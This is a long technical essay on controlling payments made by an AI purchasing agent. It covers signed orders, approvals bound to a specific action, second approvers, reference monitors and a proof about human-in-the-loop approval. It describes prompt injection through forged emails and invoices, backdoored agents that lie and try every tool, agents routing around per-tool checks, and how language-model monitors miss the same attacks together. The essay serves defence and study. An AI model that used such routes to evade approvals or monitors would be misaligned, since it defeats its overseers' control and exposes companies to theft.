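4. Its policy allows the payment, refuses it or requires approval. If approval is necessary, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a request number.
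5. The director opens a page that the gateway sends straight to her phone. The page shows a card built from Δ.
6. If she approves, her passkey signs a value c that contains h. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the request number. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the payment described in Δ.

If the agent sends different details at the last step, their hash doesn't match and the gateway refuses. The value that the passkey signs is:

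```
c = H(JCS({tag, h, request number, nonce, g}))
```

The tag identifies the format. The request number and the nonce, a one-time number, stop anyone from reusing the signature for another request. The director can also tick a box to allow similar payments, and g is the hash of that wider permission. If she doesn't tick it, g is empty, and nobody can add a permission later without invalidating her signature.

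For this payment, the card could look like this, with the account number in full:

```
PAY 48,000.00 EUR

To account     DE...17
Supplier       S-2207, account on file
Invoice        INV-8841
Valid until    17:00

Explanation from the agent (may be false)
  [tap to open]
```

The gateway should use its own records to decide whether to display "account on file", since the agent could claim this about any account. ASU's cards list every recipient in the title, make unusual characters visible, and keep names the agent chose separate from the gateway's own labels.

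The permission for similar payments fixes the recipient and account. The director can allow a range of amounts, up to a limit, and the permission has an expiry and a maximum number of uses. To limit repeated requests, ASU allows one pending card per session and three per user, and blocks the requester after three refusals. The gateway adds a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay is the director's reading time.

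Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols against an attacker who can send any message. All 53 statements they tested about ASU and several weaker designs came out as expected. The main guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the rightful owner can enrol the first key.
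- The page shows the same action that it asks the passkey to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. For example, if the director relies on the agent's explanation, her signature still correctly identifies the payment, but she may have thought she was approving something else. The company can secure the first key through its enrolment procedure, and it must protect the approval page as carefully as the gateway, but no protocol can ensure that the director reads the card.

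### What the tests measured

The researchers tested ASU against weaker forms of approval in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. They also asked 15 language models to act as approvers. Programs took the place of human subjects and had assumed habits, such as a one-in-five chance of overlooking a small change in an email address.

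| Test | Weaker approval | ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes after approval: attacks that succeed | 100% if the approval names no action | 0% |
| Agent describes its action falsely: attacks that succeed | 54% if the approver sees only the agent's description | 3% |
| The same, with an approver who believes the agent | 54% | 54%, or 5% if the card leaves out the agent's explanation |
| Language models as approvers: attacks they refuse | 30% from the agent's description | 98% |
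| Language models as approvers: harmless requests they refuse | 0% from the agent's description | 16% |

Approval binding, which ties each approval to a specific action, gave the clearest result. An approval that names no action can be used for any action, so every attack of this kind succeeded. The gateway makes only the payment it stored, so an attacker can't alter it. This result follows from the design and doesn't depend on how carefully the approver reads.

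The drop from 54% to 3% depends much more on the approver. The simulated approver in that test compared the whole card with the action the task called for, which the researchers say is better than any person could do. The remaining 3% were actions the policy allowed without asking for approval. In separate scripted tests with a less attentive approver, false descriptions succeeded every time without a trusted display and 10% of the time with ASU.

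The card did not help an approver who believed the agent's explanation, as long as that explanation was visible. The company could leave the explanation out of payment cards altogether, since the director can judge an invoice without it.

The researchers also tried a screen that showed only the payee and amount, the two details European payment rules require. With the less attentive approver and honest descriptions, 20% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card. Many of the benchmark's actions are emails, and the shorter screen left out their text and some recipients. A payee and an amount may be enough for a bank transfer, but someone approving a change to a supplier's record needs to see the old and new account numbers.

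#### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Fifteen models from nine companies each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They saw the user's original request with either the agent's description or the trusted card. In one test, the agent's description left out a recipient who would get a copy of an email. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

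Every model did better with the card, catching 90% to 100% of attacks, compared with 13% to 52% with the description. With the card, the models did worst on changes that looked plausible, catching 88% of them. A supplier's new account number could easily look plausible too.

The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate. The researchers had replaced the text of messages and files with placeholders, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited a placeholder. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. Models also differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro both caught every attack from the card, but Gemini refused no harmless requests while GPT-6 refused 39% of them.

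These results apply to the purchasing company only if the request is genuine, because the models checked actions against requests that really came from the user. If a thief forged an email from the director asking for a payment, the payment would match the request. A model could usefully compare a payment with a signed order, but its approval can't replace the director's confirmation that she sent an unsigned message.

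#### The second device and repeated requests

Using a second device added no measurable benefit. The researchers tested a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. This version matched ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The other three differed because only ASU had an option to allow similar actions.

With that option, the success rate of attacks that tried to extend an earlier approval fell from 20% to 0% with the less attentive approver, but rose from 30% to 70% with a careless one, who approved the wider permission along with the original action. The company could leave the option out for payments above a few hundred euros.

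The attacker in the experiments never controlled the computer's screen, so the trusted card on that computer was bound to work as well as the one on the phone. The reasons for using a separate device are the proofs about an agent that controls its own computer and the signature that a phone can provide to outsiders. For the company, confirming on the computer would be much better than replying in chat, but only while the agent can't alter the program that displays the confirmation.

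Repeated requests remained a serious weakness. Without limits, an agent that kept asking always got an approval from the less attentive simulated approver. With ASU's limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of cases. Limits only reduce the risk, because the chance of a wrong approval grows with each request. An approver who wrongly accepts one request in five, independently each time, would accept at least one of three requests 49% of the time. The company could therefore stop all payments to a supplier after the director's first refusal, until a colleague has spoken to her. This would delay some genuine payments, but an unexpected request for 48,000 euros is worth investigating even if she refuses it. The risk also depends on how many requests a person can review carefully, which these simulations can't measure.

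### Unsettled standards

Developers don't yet have an agreed standard for approving an agent's actions. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a person confirms an agent's decision before it takes effect. A signed object would carry the confirmation through MCP and other agent protocols. The person could also give a tool information without showing it to the agent. For example, the head of procurement could enter a supplier's new account number on a form that the purchasing agent can't read.

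CHEQ was an individual Internet-Draft, last revised in October 2025. No working group had adopted it when it expired in April 2026. Drafts expire unless their authors renew them, so expiry doesn't mean that anyone found a flaw in the design. But a company that built its approvals on CHEQ would have to maintain the protocol itself.

Several other designs overlap with it, including AP2, Microsoft's toolkit and ChainIT's protocol. Blackburn and colleagues describe a credential that is valid for one exact transaction and that the payment system uses up when it pays. Each project defines its own way to describe an action and record its approval, so a bank that can verify one project's records may be unable to read another's.

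Two systems that use the same fields can still compute different hashes if they encode the values differently. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's toolkit encodes decimal numbers in its own way, so a checking program written in another programming language would compute a different hash for three of the five numbers they tried. The program would then reject a genuine approval. Writing amounts in whole cents, as the director's manifest does, avoids this problem.

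## Requiring a second person

An approval bound to the exact payment still comes from one person. A thief can deceive the finance director, bribe her or take over both her phone and her login, and she can also misread an account number. Two-person integrity is a rule that an action needs two authorised people. Armed forces, banks and software projects each adopted a version of it to counter a different threat.

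### Nuclear weapons, banks and software

The US rule for nuclear weapons dates from the late 1950s. It required two people to act at the same time to fire a weapon, which reduced the risk that a single deranged officer would set one off, according to *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves. Iklé recalled, in a passage reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that his study had also recommended putting two people in charge of critical controls, at a time when a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon.

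The modern rules specify who counts as the second person. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at almost any operation with a weapon, and both must be able to detect a wrong procedure. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team. A guard who controls entry to the area can't form a team with someone inside it. Units must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing.

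Banks were more worried about theft by their own staff. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes two remedies. Under dual control, two people authorise the same transaction, such as a letter guaranteeing another bank's loan. Under functional separation, different people carry out complementary steps. The chapter's example is corporate purchasing, where one person decides to buy, another raises the order, a third records the delivery and a fourth matches the invoice. It argues that functional separation is often more important because it divides knowledge as well as access. An AI purchasing agent that matches invoices, keeps supplier records and submits payments combines several jobs that functional separation would give to different people.

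US bank examiners still look for this separation. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a checklist from the FDIC, the regulator that insures bank deposits, covers whether different people grant access, enter payments and approve them. Examiners also check that nobody who can send transfers has more than one set of credentials.

In software, the threat is a malicious change by one developer, or by someone using that developer's account. An early alpha version of SLSA's *Requirements* already included review by two people. At the highest level of SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, a version of the code that the project guards against direct edits. They can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Their approval covers only the final version of the change on that branch, so a later edit or a move to another branch needs a new review. The system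 must also show reviewers clearly what the change would do. For payments, approval binding and a trusted display serve the same purposes.

### Approving the supplier's new account

The company's register lets only the head of procurement order the supplier's new account, and only after a call to the supplier and a second approval. It should also list the possible second approvers, for example the treasurer, the chief accountant and the company secretary. That list should exclude:

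- the head of procurement, who made the request
- the finance director, because a thief with her key could then approve the account and order the payment
- anyone who reports to the head of procurement and might find it hard to say no
- anyone who can edit the register

The last exclusion matters because, as *Banking and Bookkeeping* warns, a system administrator could create two fictitious users and use them to approve a payment. Two people must therefore approve changes to the register as well, which the company can enforce with the signature thresholds it uses for its root file.

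The approval then runs as follows:

1. The head of procurement signs a manifest with the old and new account numbers.
2. The gateway picks an eligible approver at random and sends the request straight to that person's device. The card names the supplier but hides the new account number.
3. The approver finds the supplier's phone number in the original contract, calls, and asks the supplier to state its new account number.
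4. The approver types in the number they heard, and the gateway compares it with the manifest.
5. If the numbers match, the card shows the whole change and the approver signs its hash with their own passkey.
6. The gateway checks both signatures and makes the change.

Hiding the number makes it hard to approve the change without calling. If the approver worked from a letter that the agent had forwarded, both approvals would rest on the same source. The auditors of the German payments company Wirecard made this kind of mistake. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, for three years they relied on screenshots from Wirecard instead of checking its bank statements with the banks. In 2020 they disclosed that a quarter of the company's claimed assets could not be found.

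Neither the requester nor the agent may choose the approver. A dishonest requester would pick a friend or someone too busy to check carefully. A deceived agent could ask one colleague after another until someone agreed. If each of five colleagues would wrongly approve a forged request 10% of the time, independently, an agent that could ask all five would get approval 41% of the time. The gateway can replace an approver who is away, but a refusal should end the request.

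A case from 1962 shows the value of a refusal that nobody can bypass. *Nuclear Command and Control*, from the same textbook, describes a Soviet submarine captain who thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

The company also has to decide which payments need a second approver. If the threshold is 10,000 euros per payment, a thief can stay under it by sending many smaller payments. *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes thieves who take over the computers of two accounts clerks and make numerous four-figure payments before anyone notices, typically stealing half a million. The threshold should therefore apply to the day's total for each supplier. Blackburn and colleagues add that two simultaneous requests can each pass a limit if both are checked against the same balance, so the gateway should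 set the amount aside before it asks anyone to approve.

### A fraud that a call-back might have stopped

Between 2013 and 2015 Feezan Hameed stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank in the UK, of which only £47 million was recovered. *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes his method. Two bank employees helped him find companies with more than £1 million in their accounts. He logged in as the customer and set up a batch of large payments. He then phoned the owner or financial controller, said he was from the bank, and read out a few recent transactions as proof. He asked the victim to prove their identity with a code from their security device, and that code released the payments.

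If the victims had hung up and called the bank on a number from their own records, they would probably have reached someone who knew nothing about the call. Hameed had two accomplices inside the bank, but he couldn't have counted on one of them answering. A second approver would have forced him to deceive two people, but that would have helped only if the second had looked at the payments instead of just reading out another code because a colleague asked.

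### Signatures from k of n people

A k-of-n rule lets any k people from a list of n approve an action. The simplest way to enforce it is for the gateway to collect ordinary signatures and count the people behind them:

```
approved(change, approvals):
  people = { change.issuer }
  for a in approvals:
    person = register.owner(a.key)            or refuse "unknown key"
    person in assigned(change)                or refuse "not assigned"
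    now < a.expires                           or refuse "expired"
    verify(a.key, hash(change), a.signature)  or refuse "bad signature"
    people.add(person)
  count(people) >= 2                          or refuse "one person only"
```

The gateway must count people rather than keys, because one person may have several keys. Otherwise the finance director could approve twice, with her main key and her spare. Similarly, a treasurer standing in for the head of procurement must not both request a change and approve it.

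A threshold signature builds the rule into the key. It grew out of secret sharing, which Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. To split a key s so that any two of three people can use it, the company picks a random number a and a large prime q, and gives person i the share

```
f(i) = s + a·i   (mod q)
```

With s = 7, a = 3 and q = 11, the three shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first two people can recover the key, because 2·f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. One share alone gives no information about the key, since every possible key fits it with some value of a. To require k people, the company uses a polynomial with k coefficients instead of a line.

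Secret sharing has a weakness for repeated use. Whoever puts the shares together has the whole key and can sign alone from then on. A threshold signature avoids this by combining partial signatures. In a common type of signature, the signer computes z = r + c·s, where r is a fresh random number and c is a hash that depends on the message. Two people can compute their parts separately:

```
z1 = r1 + c·2·f(1)
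z2 = r2 − c·f(2)
z1 + z2 = (r1 + r2) + c·s
```

The gateway sends the same change to each approver's device, adds the two partial signatures, and checks the result against a single public key. The sum is a valid signature under the private key s, though no device ever held s. Real schemes add steps that protect against a participant who cheats.

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
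| What the receiver must store | Every approver's public key, and the rule | One public key |
| Works with ordinary passkeys | Yes | No |
| Shows who approved | Yes | Only if the gateway keeps a record |
| If the receiver stops enforcing the rule | One signature is enough | One share still can't produce a signature |

The last row matters in practice when an order leaves the company. *Banking and Bookkeeping* reports that banks in California began to ignore requests for two signatures on cheques after installing new processing equipment. Separate signatures suit the purchasing company's own gateway, which already has everyone's passkeys. A threshold signature would be better for orders to a bank, if the bank accepts one.

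### What a shared error does to the arithmetic

Suppose a forged request deceives each of two approvers 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, it deceives both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and adding a third such approver reduces that to 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance that something deceives everyone at once, such as a false screen that all of them look at. If p is each person's own error rate, s the chance of the shared error and n the number of people who must approve, the forgery succeeds with probability

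```
F(n) = s + (1 − s)·pⁿ
```

If approvers share a screen that is false 5% of the time, and each independently errs 10% of the time when it is accurate, one approver fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5% of cases and two both fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%. A third brings the figure only to 5.1%, and no number of people can bring it below 5%. If two approvers instead use separate screens, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, each approver still fails 14.5% of the time, but both fail together only 2.1% of the time, which is less often than any number of approvers sharing a screen.

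Requiring more people also delays honest payments. This table assumes that each person is away 10% of the time and that the request goes to everyone on the list:

| Approvals needed | Forgery succeeds, independent errors | With a 5% shared error | Too few people available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27.1% |
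| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |

A 2-of-3 rule makes forgery easier than a 2-of-2 rule because a thief can fail with one person and still succeed. If the gateway sends the request to two people, contacts the third only when one of them is away, and stops if anyone refuses, the risk returns to the 2-of-2 level and the company keeps the better availability.

### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit held the funds in a cold wallet, which keeps its signing keys offline, and managed the wallet with Safe{Wallet}, a product that requires several people to approve each transaction. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* says Bybit's wallet needed at least three signers.

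The attackers changed the web page that the signers used and left the signature scheme alone. Bybit said its forensic review found that the attackers had entered Safe's systems with a Safe developer's compromised credentials. Bybit had an interest in blaming someone else, but CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe's own statement also traced the attack to a compromised machine. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*, citing the forensic reports, says the malicious code was added to Safe's website on 19 February and did nothing until Bybit made a routine transfer two days later.

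Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. He said in a livestream two hours after the theft that all the signers had seen the correct destination address on the screen and had confirmed that the page came from Safe, according to the summary in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. But the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

This was the shared error in the formula, and a fourth or tenth signer looking at the same page would have approved too. The signers had another source of information in the hardware devices they signed with. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faults them for approving without checking the full details there. A device's screen helps only if it describes the transaction in terms that a person can compare with what they intended.

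The purchasing company would have the same weakness if everyone approved changes on one signing site. The agent can't tamper with a trusted display, but an attacker may still take over whoever provides it. The head of procurement and the second approver should therefore use separate programs, on different servers with different administrators. If the first program showed a false page, the second would still show the account number in the signed manifest, and the second approver would notice that it differed from the one the supplier had given by phone. The two clerks in the textbook's fraud lacked this protection because their computers had identical settings and updates, and such computers tend to be vulnerable to the same attack.

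### Can a language model be the second approver?

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people have to review any code change an AI agent submits. An organisation may let a "trusted robot" skip the review in defined situations, as long as no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. That condition suits a conventional program, but a sentence in an invoice can change a language model's decision without changing its code.

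Models have advantages as approvers. They don't get tired, they read every field, and in Kodathala and colleagues' tests they caught nearly all attacks when they saw a trusted display. It is less clear whether a second model would catch what the first one missed.

The available evidence suggests that models often fail together, at least when they get the same flawed input. The email description with a missing recipient fooled every model that Kodathala and colleagues tested, and the loss of one warning made several of Hu's monitors less cautious. Neither result gives the rate at which a particular pair of models would fail on the same forged payment, and that rate can make a large difference. If each model misses a share p of forgeries and their errors have correlation ρ, then

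```
both miss = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)
```

If each model misses 10% of forgeries (p = 10%), 1% get past both when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. The company can estimate this joint miss rate by giving both models the same few hundred forged requests and counting how many both approve.

A thief would also find it much harder to practise on the treasurer than on a model. Anyone who knows which public model the company uses can try thousands of versions of a forged invoice on it in private, then send the one that worked.

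For bank details and large payments, a model should be able to stop a change but never supply one of the two approvals. That way it can't make a forgery easier, and a false alarm only means that someone has to take the time to look at it. The model should see the manifest and the company's own records but not the email or the agent's explanation, so that hidden text has fewer ways to reach it. For small purchase orders that nobody would otherwise review, a model's check is better than none.

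### Second approvers who approve everything

Critics of two-person rules say that the second person soon stops looking. An accident in the US Air Force in 2007 supports them. If each of five checks misses an error one time in ten, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how a crew loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, after five separate checks had failed:

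1. The handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule.
2. The ground crew didn't wait for the inspection to finish.
3. They also didn't look through the glass portholes that would have shown the live warheads.
4. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them.
5. The navigator didn't inspect the wing that carried the live missiles.

The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. The chapter concludes that people rely on others and slack off.

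Two approvers can miss more forgeries than one if each checks less carefully because the other will also check. If each misses 32% of forgeries as a result, the pair misses 0.32 × 0.32 = 10.2%, even if their errors are independent. One careful approver who misses 10% would do slightly better.

Some quantitative evidence on official checkers comes from corporate fraud rather than payment approvals. *Banking and Bookkeeping* cites a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of 230 frauds at US companies between 1996 and 2004. Before the law changed in 2002, auditors revealed 14% of the cases, the stock market regulator 6% and ordinary employees 19%. The chapter suggests that what matters most is who knows what is going on. For the purchasing company, this favours an approver who knows the supplier over a senior manager who signs every request without checking it.

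The objection is strongest against a button that says "approve". An approver who has to type in an account number they were given by phone can't finish the task without doing some of the checking. Even a mediocre second check is useful if the first approver stays careful. If the first approver misses 10% of forgeries and the second catches only half of those, 5% of all forgeries get through.

The company can also require a second approval less often. *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes a "compliance budget", the limited time and effort that staff will put into security routines before they start working around them. A second approval for every invoice would use it up within weeks. Suppliers seldom change their bank accounts, so a ten-minute call for each change takes much less time and effort, and it covers the change the thief must make to collect the 48,000 euros.

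## What still works when the agent itself is untrusted

The two approvals for the supplier's new account protect the company only if the software that changes the account requires both. If the purchasing agent has another way into the accounting system, or controls the program that counts approvals, it can put a thief's account on file without either approval. How much protection remains depends on what has gone wrong with the agent and where the checks run.

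### Four ways an agent can go wrong

Suppose the agent tries to send 48,000 euros to the wrong account. There are four possible explanations:

1. The agent is deceived. The model has read a forged email, or hidden text in an invoice, and treats it as the director's order.
2. The agent is faulty. Nobody has attacked it, but the model has swapped two digits of the account number.
3. The agent works against its principal. The model is trying to get the money out, perhaps because someone trained it to do so when it reads a certain phrase. It may wait for a good moment, lie about what it has done and try every tool it has.
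4. The agent's host is compromised. An attacker, or the agent itself, controls the computer that runs the agent, including the harness and any keys, logs and screens on that computer.

As long as the host has not been compromised, the harness runs as its developers wrote it, and its checks still work even if the model is hostile. Anyone who controls the host can turn those checks off.

A check outside the model can refuse a harmful request without establishing why the model made it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, points out that a request caused by hidden text and one caused by a backdoor in the model look the same when they reach the check, so the same rule refuses both. This is useful because nobody has a reliable way to find such backdoors.

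### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user asked it to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file there. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the bills.

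The paper defines the problem with four conditions. Here U is the user, D is the deputy, and Priv is the set of actions each may perform:

```
action is not in Priv(U)
action is in Priv(D)
U sends D a request
D performs the action because of that request
```

A thief who emails the purchasing agent fits this definition, since he can't change the supplier's bank details but the agent can. The finance director fits it too, even though the agent has correctly identified her. She may order payments but not changes to bank details, so if the agent makes such a change at her request, it uses authority that the company never gave her. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a similar example, in which a correctly identified employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and the agent uses its own access to the personnel database.

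Language models make the problem harder to contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the compiler received an explicit request, whereas an agent may find the attacker's request inside a document it was only supposed to summarise. The agent's decision to act is also probabilistic, and its authority may be spread across several agents and services.

Many developers restrict which tools an agent can use and leave the details of each call to the model. Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. In the versions examined, all three could limit the choice of tools, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. In a demonstration similar to the forged message from the finance director, a compromised model issued a call to replace a merchant's payout account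 with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. A small program called ScopeGate blocked it because the new account wasn't on a list of verified accounts.

ScopeGate's results depend on keeping that list away from the model. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts a request could corrupt the policy too. The program blocked all 48 requests in a set designed to get past it, but only after the tests had exposed a bug. An early version accepted the special value "NaN" ("not a number") as a payment amount, because the rule refused only amounts above a limit and NaN is never greater than anything. The corrected rule accepts only an ordinary number between zero and the limit.

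Signatures do not prevent confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a system in which a trusted program authenticated incoming records with a secret key. Records containing an attacker's instructions passed the check once that program had processed them. Three of the four models tested then tried to carry out the instructions every time, and the fourth did so 62% of the time. The check worked as designed, but it only established who had processed the record, not whether its content carried authority. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if its mail server signed every incoming email and the agent treated that signature as approval.

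*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves that two conditions together rule out confused deputies. The system must check the operation and resource that an action really affects, and it must trace each action back to the request that caused it and the authority behind that request. Tracing causes through a language model is difficult, because everything the model has read may have influenced its output. The manifest avoids this problem because the gateway requires every payment to cite a signed order and match that order's fields, whichever sentence led the model to request the payment.

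### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that a system checks every action that needs permission, every time. Software that does this is called a reference monitor, and it must meet three criteria: nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply these criteria to AI agents and conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of them.

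Researchers compared agents with operating systems, which have had decades to develop such protections. Of 116 mechanisms in standard textbooks, 65 had no counterpart in agents, and most of those were protections. In experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), access checks were built into individual tools, so if one tool refused to change a file, the agent could make the change with a different tool. Similarly, a payment tool that checks signatures won't protect the purchasing company if the agent can also use a browser logged in to the bank.

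All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user when they resumed work, and accepted the time of day from a tool. A company that lets its agent store the result "signature valid" in the conversation therefore risks the agent trusting a forged result, and letting the agent decide whether an order has expired risks a decision based on a false time.

Complete mediation depends mostly on removing the agent's other routes to its tools. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools. The tools accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a certificate, so an agent that contacts a tool directly gets no answer. The gateway's log therefore also includes every call to those tools. The purchasing company should likewise give its bank credentials only to the gateway, and block direct network access from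 the agent's host to the bank and the accounting system.

A check on the agent's tools covers only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* (2026) instead puts its monitor at the boundary of the agent's isolated environment, which all data must cross to enter or leave. This monitor catches a payment that a script sends without using the payment tool. It can also hold an action and release it later. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide immediately, often without enough information, so it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. If the *Kairos* monitor refuses an action it has been holding, it must tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had gone through.

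### Where to put the check

A company can check a payment in the model, in the harness, in a separate gateway, or at the bank or accounting system that carries it out.

| Place | What it has to go on | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole conversation, including forged text | Deception, a fault or a hostile model |
| Harness | The original email, the signature and the model's request | Control of the agent's host, or a tool that skips the harness |
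| Separate gateway | The signed order, the register and the exact payment | Control of the gateway, or a route around it |
| Bank or accounting system | The payment and whatever proof comes with it | Control of the bank or accounting system itself |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to get around, while a check close to the resource is hard to avoid but may have little context. Only the service that performs the action can reliably refuse a request that has bypassed every other check.

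A bank that receives only a valid login, an amount and an account number can't tell a legitimate payment from a theft, because all three look normal. The company could also send the director's signed order with the payment. The bank would hold her public key, check her signature over the amount and account, and reject an order it had already carried out. An attacker who controlled both the agent and the gateway could then delay or block payments, but couldn't send 48,000 euros anywhere the director hadn't approved.

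If the bank can't read the company's manifests, it can confirm the director's approval through its own process. It can send the payment details to her device and require a code tied to those details, so that the evidence comes from her and not from the company's software. For changes to supplier records, the accounting system should check both signatures itself. Otherwise anyone who takes over the gateway can put the thief's account on file, and the director may later approve a payment to it.

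The company still needs the gateway, because the bank doesn't know the supplier's usual account or whether the goods arrived. But checks in several places can disagree. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) warns that the code at each point has to translate an action into a policy query, and may lose a detail or change a number. If one program passes on an amount in cents and another reads it as euros, the same policy can produce two different decisions.

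### What each scheme still proves

The next table assumes that a gateway outside the agent's host checks every payment and every change to a supplier's record. Without this gateway, none of the schemes would stop an attacker who controls the host.

| Scheme | Agent is deceived | Agent is faulty | Agent works against its principal | Host is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | Stops a forged email, which has no valid signature | Stops a wrong account number, because the gateway pays the one in the order | Stops payments nobody ordered, but the agent can ignore a real order | The same, if the director's key is on another device |
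| Transparency log | Exposes an order that a thief signed with a stolen key | Exposes forged orders but not mistakes in carrying out real ones | Exposes forged orders but not actions taken without an order | The same, if the log and monitor run elsewhere |
| Agent's own signature | Shows which agent made the request, not that the request was right | Shows which agent made the mistake | Shows which agent acted, but the agent can sign lies | Shows only that someone could use the key |
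| Narrowed permissions | Limit the damage to what the original order allowed | The same | The same, but the agent may use everything it is allowed | The same, if the receiving service works out the limits itself |
| Approval on a trusted display | Shows the director the thief's account number | Shows her the wrong number | Shows her the real action, but the agent can try to persuade her first | Works only if the display is on a device the attacker can't control |
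| Second approver | Works if that person calls the supplier | The same | Works if the gateway chooses the approver | Works if the gateway counts approvals made on separate devices |

A signed order remains good evidence of what the principal wanted even if the agent misbehaves. If the director ordered a payment to the account ending in 17 and the money went to the one ending in 71, she can prove that she never ordered the payment to 71. Her signature can't show whether the agent obeyed her, so proof of what happened has to come from the bank.

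The agent's signature is weaker evidence than the director's, because the agent can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. This holds even when the agent signs every prompt it passes on, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design.

### A human, a platform and a service

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of what human approval requires when an attacker controls the agent's whole computer. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step that the agent can't take over. The model has three parties: a human, the platform that the agent controls, and a service that carries out approved actions. In the running example, these are the director, her laptop and the bank.

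A protocol in this model has two stages. During enrolment, the service obtains a key for checking approvals. During approval, the human sees a message such as "pay 48,000 euros to DE...17", and the service receives a proof if she agrees. The protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol and the human approves a message, the service accepts it.
- Approval-binding: whatever the attacker does, the service never accepts a message that the human did not see and approve.

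In the simplest arrangement, everything between the human and the service passes through the platform. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can then satisfy both conditions. The proof runs as follows:

1. The agent runs a simulated director on the laptop, a program that takes the same steps as she would and approves everything.
2. It delivers every message meant for her to the simulation and sends the simulation's replies to the bank.
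3. The bank receives exactly the messages that a real approval would have produced.
4. Completeness requires the bank to accept a real approval, so it accepts this one.
5. The real director has seen no request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the agent does any calculation that the laptop would have done for the director. The proof assumes that the parties start without shared secrets, so she has no password that the simulation lacks. If she had agreed on one at a bank branch, the branch would count as a fourth party that the agent doesn't control. Even then, the agent would learn the password the first time she typed it on the laptop.

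The theory therefore needs a trusted entity, which is usually a device but can be a place such as a branch. It must have a suitable connection to each side:

- The device can show the human something the agent can't read, or the human can tell the device something the agent can't forge.
- The service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

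A secure protocol exists if and only if the device has such a connection to both the service and the director. If the device has no such connection to the service, the agent can impersonate both the device and the director to the service. If the device has no such connection to the director, the agent can impersonate her to the device.

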